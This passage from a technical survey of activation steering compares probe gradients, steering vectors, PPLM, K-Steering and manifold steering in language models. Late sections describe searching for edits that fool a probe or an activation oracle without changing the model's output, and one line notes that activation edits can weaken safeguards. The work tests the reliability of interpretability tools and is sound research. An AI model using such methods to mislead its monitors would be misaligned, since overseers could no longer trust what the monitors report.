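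Their proposed correction, "sharp removal", has better support. It subtracts the sharp part:

v_cleaned = v − Σ (eᵢ · v)eᵢ

where the eᵢ are the 15 sharpest directions, each of length 1. The cleaned vector has a cosine of more than 0.97 with the original, but it worked better in all 25 conditions where they generated text. For example, a vector meant to strengthen refusals reduced Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, whereas the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%.

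One could apply the same subtraction to a probe's gradient, but removing the sharpest directions would not make the edited activation more natural. In the setting Azizi and colleagues checked, the 15 sharpest directions overlapped with the 15 directions in which activations vary most only about as much as two random sets of directions would.

### Can the network be both sharp and nearly linear?

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) found that individual transformer layers are close to linear around natural activations. They computed each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that relates small changes in its input to changes in its output, at 50 natural activations in Gemma-2-2B. An exactly linear layer would have the same Jacobian at all of them. They scored how well the Jacobians' strongest directions matched,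 with 1 for a perfect match. The scores were about 0.8 in early and late layers but lower in the middle layers, where even prompts about the same topic scored about 0.5.

This is consistent with the curvature results, because the loss can curve sharply in some directions even when the network is linear. Suppose the choice between two words depends only on z = w · h, with w = (3, 4), and the loss is the usual cross-entropy. The matrix of second derivatives is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where p is the target word's probability. When p is 0.5, the curvature is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 along w and zero at a right angle to it. Moving h along w is also the shortest way to change the choice of word. All the curvature comes from the softmax and the loss, since z is linear in h.

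Azizi and colleagues derive the general version of this term and expect it to dominate their Hessian. A sharp direction is therefore mainly one that strongly affects the logits, which doesn't explain why steering along it would backfire. Their explanation is that the slopes vary erratically between inputs. The similar Jacobians are some evidence against this, although differences could build up over many layers.

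The two studies also used different step sizes. Azizi and colleagues applied the steering vector at normal strength and measured curvature using steps of 0.01 around that point. They tested behaviour at strengths from 0.25 to 5. The Jacobians describe infinitesimal steps from natural activations. For larger steps, Skifstad and colleagues bound the linear approximation's error for a layer by ½K‖δ‖², where δ is the change and K is a constant for that layer, so doubling the step can quadruple the error.

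Neither study gives a safe size for a probe-based edit in another model. A simple check is to halve the edit and see whether its effect on the logits also halves.

### Following the curve of natural activations

If natural activations lie along a curve, a long straight step can leave the curve even when it points toward the right place. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied this with Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533, 460, 689". After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The activations for means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, formed a smooth curve.

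They then tried to change the model's inferred mean from 300 to 500 without affecting the spread. The straight-line edit added half of the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The curved edit followed a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for the means in between. Both could bring the predicted mean to 500, but the straight edit made the predictions much more spread out, while the curved one kept the standard deviation close to 100. The paper shows this difference only in plots. For comparison, an even mixture of the distributions for 300 and 700 also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is 224.

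Adding the difference between the probe weights for 700 and 300 also widened the predictions. Sarfati and colleagues got better results by changing the direction gradually, using probes for the values in between, but this worked only for means between about 300 and 500. A probe trained to separate two neighbouring means also became less accurate further along the curve. Recomputing the gradient of a single linear probe at each step wouldn't help, because the gradient always lies along the same line.

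Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, measured the difference on questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from one answer to another in 50 steps, and added up how far the model's output probabilities were from its natural ones along the way:

| Answers | Straight line | Fitted curve |
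|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On the curve, probability moved from each day to the next. On the straight line, it jumped between days that weren't neighbours.

Wurgaft and colleagues also started from natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce them, and the results roughly followed the curve. This is weaker support than the table, because they searched only within 32 directions chosen from natural activations.

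Grammatical number has only two values in English, so there may be no curve to follow. But both paths in these experiments begin and end at average natural activations, and the straight path causes problems between those endpoints. An edit that stops as soon as a probe's label flips also stops between the singular and plural averages. If singular and plural activations form separate clusters, the edited activation lies in the gap between them, where the network has had little training. Continuing to the plural average would avoid the gap but require a larger change.

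### Right answer, wrong pathway

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from natural activations into harmless ones, which don't affect the later layers, and "pernicious" ones, which trigger hidden pathways. A hidden pathway is a computation that never happens on real inputs but can still produce the expected answer.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can tell them apart. They gave four language models extra units that output zero on every test sentence but could switch on when an edit produced unusual activations in later layers. The models had to choose between "he" and "she" or between "is" and "are". After a successful edit, Liu and Chen switched the units off to see whether the success depended on them.

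Distance from natural activations at the edited layer was a poor way to detect edits that relied on hidden pathways. For pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model, because these edits were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision.

A check on the later layers worked better. It restricted each neuron there to the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This usually identified the false successes when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

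Searches that optimise the model's answer often found the planted pathways. When the pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of such a search's successes on pronouns relied on the pathways. A probe's gradient doesn't depend on the model's answer, so following it doesn't favour hidden pathways, although it could still trigger one by accident.

### What it costs to stay close

The simplest precaution is to keep edits small, but small edits change fewer outputs, as the attacks on BERT's last layer showed. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes the same trade-off in its model of steering, where stronger steering moves activations further from natural ones and makes the output less valid. Limiting the size of an edit also doesn't stop it from moving the activation in an unnatural direction.

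Another option is to penalise unnatural activations during the search. Liu and Chen did this in GPT-2 by penalising the distance between later activations and those that normally accompany the desired answer. Both for pronouns and for pathways that pushed neurons out of range, success fell only slightly, from 94–98% to 87–89%, while the share of successes that relied on hidden pathways fell from nearly all to less than 5%. However, when they barred the search from the directions the model uses, 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still relied on hidden pathways.

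Using this penalty with a probe would also build the expected verb into the search, as HDMI does, because it would pull the later layers towards activations that accompany "lock". Penalising distance from natural activations in general, whichever verb they accompany, would avoid this problem.

Researchers can also copy an activation from a matched sentence, such as "The boys with the keys ___ the door". In the unmodified models that Liu and Chen tested, none of the successful edits of this kind relied on neurons outside their natural range. But copying is less precise, because it transfers every difference between the sentences. At BERT's last layer the test is also trivial, because BERT outputs its prediction for the other sentence. At earlier layers, the copied activation is natural, but its combination with the rest of the original sentence usually isn't.

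Comparing the perturbed activation with those of matched sentences may be more useful. If it is much further from the activation for "The boys" than the activations for two similar plural sentences are from each other, the edit has probably changed more than grammatical number. This comparison doesn't weaken the edit.

### Can an unnatural activation still be evidence?

A perturbation can produce exactly the change a researcher expects by acting through a hidden pathway, so the change doesn't show that the model would produce the perturbed activation from a real input. Mishra and colleagues compare steering to moving a muscle by external stimulation instead of through natural motor control. Such an experiment shows that a signal can cause the movement, but not that the brain normally sends it.

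A perturbed activation can be informative even if no real input would produce it, because the network may still apply its usual computation to it. Othello-GPT did so when its activations were edited to represent boards that no legal game can reach. This strengthened the evidence that it uses an internal board state to predict moves, since it could not have memorised games that reach those boards.

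Hidden pathways also seem fairly rare in the unmodified models that researchers have checked. Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successful edits on "is" and "are" relied heavily on such neurons when the search had to avoid the most obvious directions. These figures could be too low, because the check detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of neurons was unnatural.

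How much an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim. It is acceptable if a researcher only wants to show that a direction can control the verb BERT predicts. To show that BERT uses that direction when it reads "The boy with the keys", the researcher also needs evidence that the later layers respond to the perturbed activation as they do to real plural subjects. One test is to restrict later neurons to their natural ranges. If BERT still switches to the plural verb "lock", out-of-range values in those neurons are unlikely to be the cause.

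## How do probe gradients relate to activation steering?

For a linear probe with two classes, following the logit's gradient is the same operation as adding a steering vector. The gradient is the weight vector w for every activation, so T steps of size α turn h into

h + Tαw

This is steering with the vector w at strength Tα. Nanda and colleagues edited Othello-GPT this way by adding a probe's weights to the model's activations.

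Following the gradient of the log posterior instead keeps the direction but changes the step size. Each step adds α(1 − p)w, where p is the probability of the target label. The factor 1 − p is 0.73 for an activation with a logit of −1 and 0.05 for one with a logit of 3, so the first activation's step is about 15 times as large, whereas a steering vector moves both by the same amount. FGSM also amounts to a steering vector here, because ε·sign(w) is the same for every activation.

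With a nonlinear probe, the gradient's direction depends on the activation. An MLP probe with ReLU units, for example, works like a large collection of steering vectors, one for each linear region.

In Othello-GPT, a nonlinear probe's gradient can make a disc black by pushing the activation towards "mine" on Black's turns and towards "yours" on White's. But these opposite directions roughly cancel in the difference between the average activations for black and white discs.

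### Steering without computing a gradient

The most common steering vectors are differences between average activations. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used a version called contrastive activation addition (CAA) on Llama 2-7B-Chat. One set of questions tested whether the model preferred small immediate rewards, such as 10 dollars now over 100 dollars in a week. Braun gave the model each question twice, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, and recorded the activations at the answer. The steering vector is

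s = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages for the two answers. Adding s at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength, should make the model favour immediate rewards.

Although this recipe doesn't use a gradient, s is the gradient of a simple probe. Suppose a probe scores each activation by how much closer it is to μ₊ than to μ₋:

½‖h − μ₋‖² − ½‖h − μ₊‖²

The gradient of the nearest-mean probe is (h − μ₋) − (h − μ₊), which equals μ₊ − μ₋ for every h. Choosing between a difference of means and logistic regression weights therefore means choosing between two linear probes. The nearest-mean probe ignores how activations vary within each class, so its weights don't include coordinates that help only by cancelling noise.

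### PPLM: a classifier's gradient at every word

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used a classifier's gradient to control text generation before steering vectors became popular. Their method, PPLM, steers a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 without changing its weights.

PPLM edits the keys and values that GPT-2 stores for earlier words. A key determines how much attention later positions pay to a word, and a value contains the information they receive from it. At each new word, the method does the following:

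1. Run GPT-2 and compute the log probability that the text has the desired attribute.
2. Differentiate this log probability with respect to the stored keys and values, and move them a small step along the gradient.
3. Repeat this 3 to 10 times.
4. Compute new word probabilities from the changed keys and values, and sample the next word.

The attribute model can be a list of words about a topic, in which case the attribute's probability is the total probability GPT-2 gives to those words. For sentiment, the attribute model is a single-layer classifier applied to GPT-2's averaged final activations. In both cases the gradient passes back through GPT-2 to the keys and values, so the update changes from word to word even though the sentiment classifier has only one layer.

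Dathathri and colleagues warn that without further constraints this procedure soon produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". They add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the changed word probabilities are from the original ones. They also sample from a mixture of the two distributions, proportional to

p̃^γ · p^(1−γ)

where p̃ is the changed probability of a word, p is the original, and γ is between 0.8 and 0.95.

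Human raters judged whether the resulting texts had the desired attribute and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. "Ranking" in the table means generating several texts, discarding repetitive ones, and keeping the one with the best attribute score.

| Method | On topic | Fluency, topic | Desired sentiment | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
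| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient updates only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, most of the effect came from the gradient. For sentiment, ranking alone was as effective as the gradient alone and produced much more fluent text, so the 73.7% reflects ranking as well as steering. The combination also scored highest on a separate sentiment classifier that Dathathri and colleagues trained on other film reviews, but by a smaller margin. The scores were 52.2% for unmodified GPT-2, 64.4% for the gradient alone and 78.8% for both.

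The attribute can also differ from what the user intended. When PPLM continued the words "The chicken" with negative sentiment, one result began "The chickenpox epidemic may be over". The classifier measures only whether text is negative, so the text doesn't have to be about chickens.

### K-Steering: several behaviours with one classifier

PPLM was designed to use one attribute model at a time or a weighted combination of separate models. *Beyond Linear Steering* introduces K-Steering, which trains one nonlinear classifier for all the behaviours a user might want to add or remove. The classifier is an MLP with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and one output logit per behaviour. K-Steering trains it on activations at the last position of each training text, then applies it at every position.

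The user chooses a set of behaviours to encourage and a set to avoid. The loss is

L = (mean logit of the behaviours to avoid) − (mean logit of the behaviours to encourage)

Lowering L raises the wanted logits and lowers the unwanted ones. K-Steering recomputes the gradient at each step and shrinks the step size:

a ← a − αγᵏ∇L

where a is the activation, k counts the steps from zero, α is the initial step size and γ is the decay rate. With α = 1 and γ = 0.5, the first three steps multiply the gradient by 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The loss uses raw logits, so the gradient doesn't vanish when the classifier is confident.

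A separate procedure removes a behaviour in one step. It computes the gradient v of the unwanted logit and reflects the activation:

a′ = a − 2(a · v / v · v)v

If a = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), the result is (−3, 1). Ordinary ablation would set the component along v to zero and give (0, 1).

If an activation's component along v is already negative, the reflection makes it positive, a case the paper doesn't discuss. For a linear logit equal to the first coordinate, the activation (−3, 1) has a logit of −3, and reflection raises it to 3. The procedure would then add the behaviour it was meant to remove. Reflecting only when a · v is positive would avoid this.

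*Beyond Linear Steering* presents K-Steering as a way to avoid assuming that behaviours combine linearly, but a single step still combines them linearly, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. At a given activation, one step towards three behaviours is exactly the average of the single steps towards each, as if one had averaged three steering vectors. Single-step K-Steering differs from vector averaging because its directions depend on the activation. Interactions between the behaviours can affect the direction only from the second step onwards.

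### How K-Steering compared with steering vectors

The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They used GPT-4o mini to write two datasets. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that one can answer in different tones, such as expert, casual or empathetic. DebateMix has 978 debate questions and ten styles of argument, such as citing precedent or building an analogy.

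One comparison method, CAA, used a vector built from 100 pairs of texts for each behaviour and averaged the vectors for combinations of behaviours. The other, deep causal transcoding (DCT), finds vectors without labels by looking for changes at one layer that strongly affect a later one. DCT produced 256 vectors, and the researchers matched each behaviour to the vector that most increased that behaviour's score.

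The main score is the average rise in the probability that a classifier of final-layer activations gives to the target behaviours. These are the results with one gradient step at one layer:

| Behaviours at once | Method | ToneBank: OLMo | ToneBank: Llama | ToneBank: Mistral | DebateMix: OLMo | DebateMix: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAA | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 1 | DCT | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
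| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | CAA | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 2 | DCT | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | CAA | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | DCT | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

K-Steering scored highest or tied for highest in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was Mistral with two tones, where CAA scored 0.12 and K-Steering 0.09. The paper's text nevertheless reports that K-Steering won throughout. K-Steering's advantage was biggest with a single behaviour, which is surprising for a method designed for combinations. With three behaviours, no method raised the probability by more than 0.09. K-Steering's DebateMix scores are the same for OLMo and Llama in all three rows, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

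These scores come from a validation probe with the same architecture and training procedure as the classifier that supplies the gradients, so the two may respond to the same quirks. This could favour K-Steering over CAA, which doesn't optimise against a classifier. The researchers also used the validation probe to choose the layer for K-Steering and CAA and the vectors for DCT, so all three methods were partly tuned towards the final score.

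They chose the steering strength by a different criterion, searching for the largest strength at which GPT-4o mini still rated the output as coherent for each combination of behaviours. This is a reasonable way to compare methods whose vectors have different lengths. But the required rating was only between 30 and 60 out of 100, and they told GPT-4o mini that a 50 means somewhat confused and rambling. The strength that gives the best classifier score may therefore not be one that a user would want.

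To check the classifier, the researchers used GPT-4o mini to rate how strongly the generated texts showed the target behaviours in the 15 cases where the classifier found the largest difference between K-Steering and CAA. GPT-4o mini's ratings favoured the same method as the classifier in 10 cases. Random picks would match the classifier at least that often about 15% of the time. The average ratings were also close, at 0.30 for K-Steering and 0.26 for CAA on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the cases were chosen for large differences. The classifier's advantage for K-Steering is therefore only weak evidence of a difference that readers would notice.

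### Do more steps help, and do abilities survive?

If the changes in the nonlinear classifier's gradient are useful, recomputing it at each step should help. In one DebateMix task on Llama, extra steps improved results when α was small. The best results came from two steps with α around 3, and larger values soon made the text incoherent. Across six pairs of styles, the best scores with several steps averaged 0.73, compared with 0.75 for single-step steering with a wider choice of strengths. The two methods may differ in more than the number of steps, because the single-step edits covered every layer. But these results don't show that recomputing the gradient produces better text than a single step of well-chosen strength.

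CAA averaged 0.78 in the same all-layer test. K-Steering beat it on two pairs, tied on two and lost on two. The removal procedure beat ablation of a mean-difference direction for six of the ten debate styles, but for none of the six tones.

To test whether steering harmed general ability, the researchers used 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. OLMo's accuracy was 57.9% both without steering and with K-Steering towards one, two or three tones. Llama's accuracy was 57.3% in the same four conditions. CAA reduced Llama's accuracy to between 52.8% and 55.5%.

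Averaged over many combinations of tones, MMLU accuracy stayed the same to three digits, which suggests that K-Steering hardly affected the model on these questions. This may be because the loss averages the logits over all positions in the text. The classifier processes each position separately, so averaging divides each position's gradient by the number of positions, and a fixed α moves activations less in a long prompt than in a short one. The MMLU prompts included three worked examples and were probably much longer than ToneBank's questions. A fairer test of side effects would also measure the tone of the answers on the same prompts, to confirm that the steering was still working.

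*Beyond Linear Steering* also lacks a comparison with a steering method based on logistic regression, which it lists as a limitation and attributes to the computation required. Comparing K-Steering with a linear classifier trained on the same activations would show how much of its advantage comes from nonlinearity and how much from using a classifier's weights instead of class means.

Changes to a model's activations can also weaken its safeguards, so access to a model's internals carries a safety risk.

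### Why one vector fails on some inputs

A steering vector can work on average and still push some inputs the wrong way. Suppose the change needed for a behaviour is (2, 0) for three quarters of the inputs and (−2, 0) for the rest. The average change is (1, 0), which helps the majority but moves the others opposite to the direction they need.

Braun looked for signs of this in 36 behaviours. For each one, Braun computed a CAA vector at layer 13 from 250 pairs of answers, then measured its effect on 500 new questions. The measure was how much the vector increased the logit difference between the answer that matched the behaviour and the other answer. A question counts as "anti-steerable" if the vector lowers this difference.

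When the activation differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, the steering vector had a larger effect and fewer questions were anti-steerable. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, the differences pointed in scattered directions, and some were at right angles to their average. Vectors also worked better when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

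This diagnosis suggests using a nonlinear probe, whose gradient can differ between the two groups in the example. That can work only if the activation also encodes which group an input belongs to. Braun's experiments show that fixed vectors fail where directions differ, but don't test whether probe gradients work there.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, offers a different predictor. Billa multiplies an intermediate activation by the model's output matrix, as if it came from the last layer, and checks whether the correct next word gets the highest logit. A_lin is the share of prompts where it does. Across 24 controlled pairs of concepts, the highest A_lin at any layer predicted the largest effect of mean-difference steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama-8B, steering towards a continent raised the target word's probability by 0.77,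 while steering towards odd or even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01. The correlation was only 0.18, and not significant, across five more varied tasks, such as arithmetic and analogies.

Billa also trained a nonlinear probe to correct each activation before applying the output matrix. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, this probe predicted the right word for more than 70% of prompts in each of the five tasks, but A_lin was zero and mean-difference steering had no effect. Billa infers that the layer encodes the information nonlinearly and suggests that nonlinear methods might be able to steer with it.

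The probe's accuracy may overstate what Gemma has learned, though. On geography questions, the nonlinear probe reached 100% at its best layer, while Gemma answered only 60.1% correctly. Some of the answers may come from the probe's training. If so, following the probe's gradient could easily change its answer without changing Gemma's.

Billa's claim that no method can steer a concept when both measures are low is also too strong. Fort's experiments show that a suitable activation can force a model to output almost any short text. Low scores are better evidence that the activations at that layer have no natural direction for the concept than that steering is impossible.

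### Turning gradients into a fixed vector

Drechsel and Herbold built steering vectors by averaging gradients of the language model's own loss instead of using activations. For a gender direction, they took sentences where the next word is "she" or "he", computed the gradient of the loss for each word at the same activation, and averaged the difference over many sentences. The result is a fixed vector, so applying it takes no more compute than applying a CAA vector.

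If we ignore the final rescaling, the difference between the two words' gradients at the last layer is the difference between their rows of the output matrix, which is also the direction HDMI uses. At earlier layers, the gradients vary with the context, and the average keeps what they have in common.

Drechsel and Herbold limited each edit's strength so that the model's general language score fell by no more than 1%, which means the advantage of averaged gradients over averaged activations didn't come from stronger edits. But they measured only the probability of the next word. K-Steering and PPLM aim to change whole passages, where a vector that mostly promotes one word could be much less useful.

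### Steering with the smallest change in output

The length of a vector is a poor measure of how much it disturbs a model. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, measure the disturbance by the change in the model's word probabilities instead. They add a vector u just before the output matrix W and penalise

½uᵀFu, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

Here p is the list of the model's original word probabilities. The penalty equals half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by p. For small u, it approximates the KL divergence between the changed and original probabilities.

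For example, suppose three words have probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Raising the first word's logit by 1 changes the distribution by about 0.125, while raising the third's by 1 changes it by about 0.010, because hardly any probability moves between words. Raising all three logits equally leaves the distribution unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

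The method searches for vectors that increase a reward, such as a score for answer quality, while keeping this penalty low. In six of seven combinations of model and task, it had the highest average reward among the methods tested. That average is based on the best answer found during each search, not the typical answer. Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is reliable only for small edits.

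Such a penalty would have a different effect on an edit that follows a probe. A reward depends on the model's text, so the search can't succeed without changing the output. A probe's label depends only on the activation, so searching for the edit that flips the label with the least change in output favours directions that the probe uses and the model ignores. This would be counterproductive for steering, but it is a good way to test whether a probe can be fooled.

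### Vectors that convince an activation reader

*Dreaming Vectors*, a forum post describing roughly 20 hours of work, reports an experiment of this kind. It uses an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations, in place of a small probe. Both models were versions of Gemma 2 9B.

The author asked the oracle a question such as which group of animals the model was thinking about. Starting from random noise, gradient descent then changed a vector v until the oracle gave the chosen answer, "Bird", a probability above 99%. The loss was

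L = max(0, L_oracle − 0.01) + 5(‖v‖ − 1)²

where L_oracle is the negative log probability of the chosen answer, and the second term keeps the vector's length near 1. The author then multiplied v by 300, added it to the original model's activations at layer 21, and asked for five animals.

The model listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin without the vector, and a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren with it. The search never used the original model's output, so this is some evidence that the oracle had learned directions that affect behaviour. Vectors for most other concepts were less reliable. The author estimates that the examples showed the intended effect about 40% of the time, and a vector for a male user worked only when subtracted.

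The author then added a penalty for changing the original model's final activations on neutral prompts. The new vector still led the oracle to answer that the model was thinking about birds, but the model now listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times the strength, the text became repetitive but still didn't mention birds. The mean squared change in the final activations was 1.5, compared with 52 for the vector that successfully steered the model. The pattern appeared in all three attempts with birds, but the author found no equally clear case for another concept.

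The oracle assigns its answer almost the same probability for both vectors, but only one of them changes the list of animals, so we can't use the oracle's confidence to predict whether a vector will steer the model. The experiment is small and lacks random vectors of the same length as a control. The oracle receives the vector on its own, in place of a token near the start of its computation, while the original model receives it added to an existing activation, so some disagreement between them is unsurprising.

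### What does successful steering show?

Successful steering shows that moving activations in a particular direction causes the later layers to produce the desired behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour that way.

One reason is that many different vectors can have the same effect. In *Dreaming Vectors*, most of the oracle's vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with CAA vectors for the same concept, yet some vectors of both kinds worked. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes a more extreme case. Its author started with a vector that made a model write code, then trained new ones to have a similar effect eight layers later, keeping each orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

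All 800 vectors could make the model write code through a single mechanism. Suppose the later layers respond only to the component of the activation along one direction u. Perpendicular vectors can each have a small component along u, as long as the squares of their cosines with u add up to no more than 1. This allows 800 vectors with a cosine of about 0.035 each. Each would have to be about 28 times as long as a vector along u to have the same effect. Comparing vectors at equal length would help separate those that point along the direction the later layers respond to from those that only have a small component along it.

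The layer also affects how to interpret successful steering. Billa found that mean-difference steering of factual answers worked only in Gemma's late layers, where the output matrix can already convert the activation into the right word. A vector that replaces "London" with "Paris" in those layers may only be raising the logit for "Paris", much as HDMI raises a verb's logit at the last layer.

Researchers who steer models usually try many layers and strengths and keep the ones that work. This makes sense when the aim is control, but the result is much weaker as evidence about the model's computation, because a wide enough search can find an effective edit that has little to do with the property being studied. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the layer and strength on one set of inputs and testing them on another.
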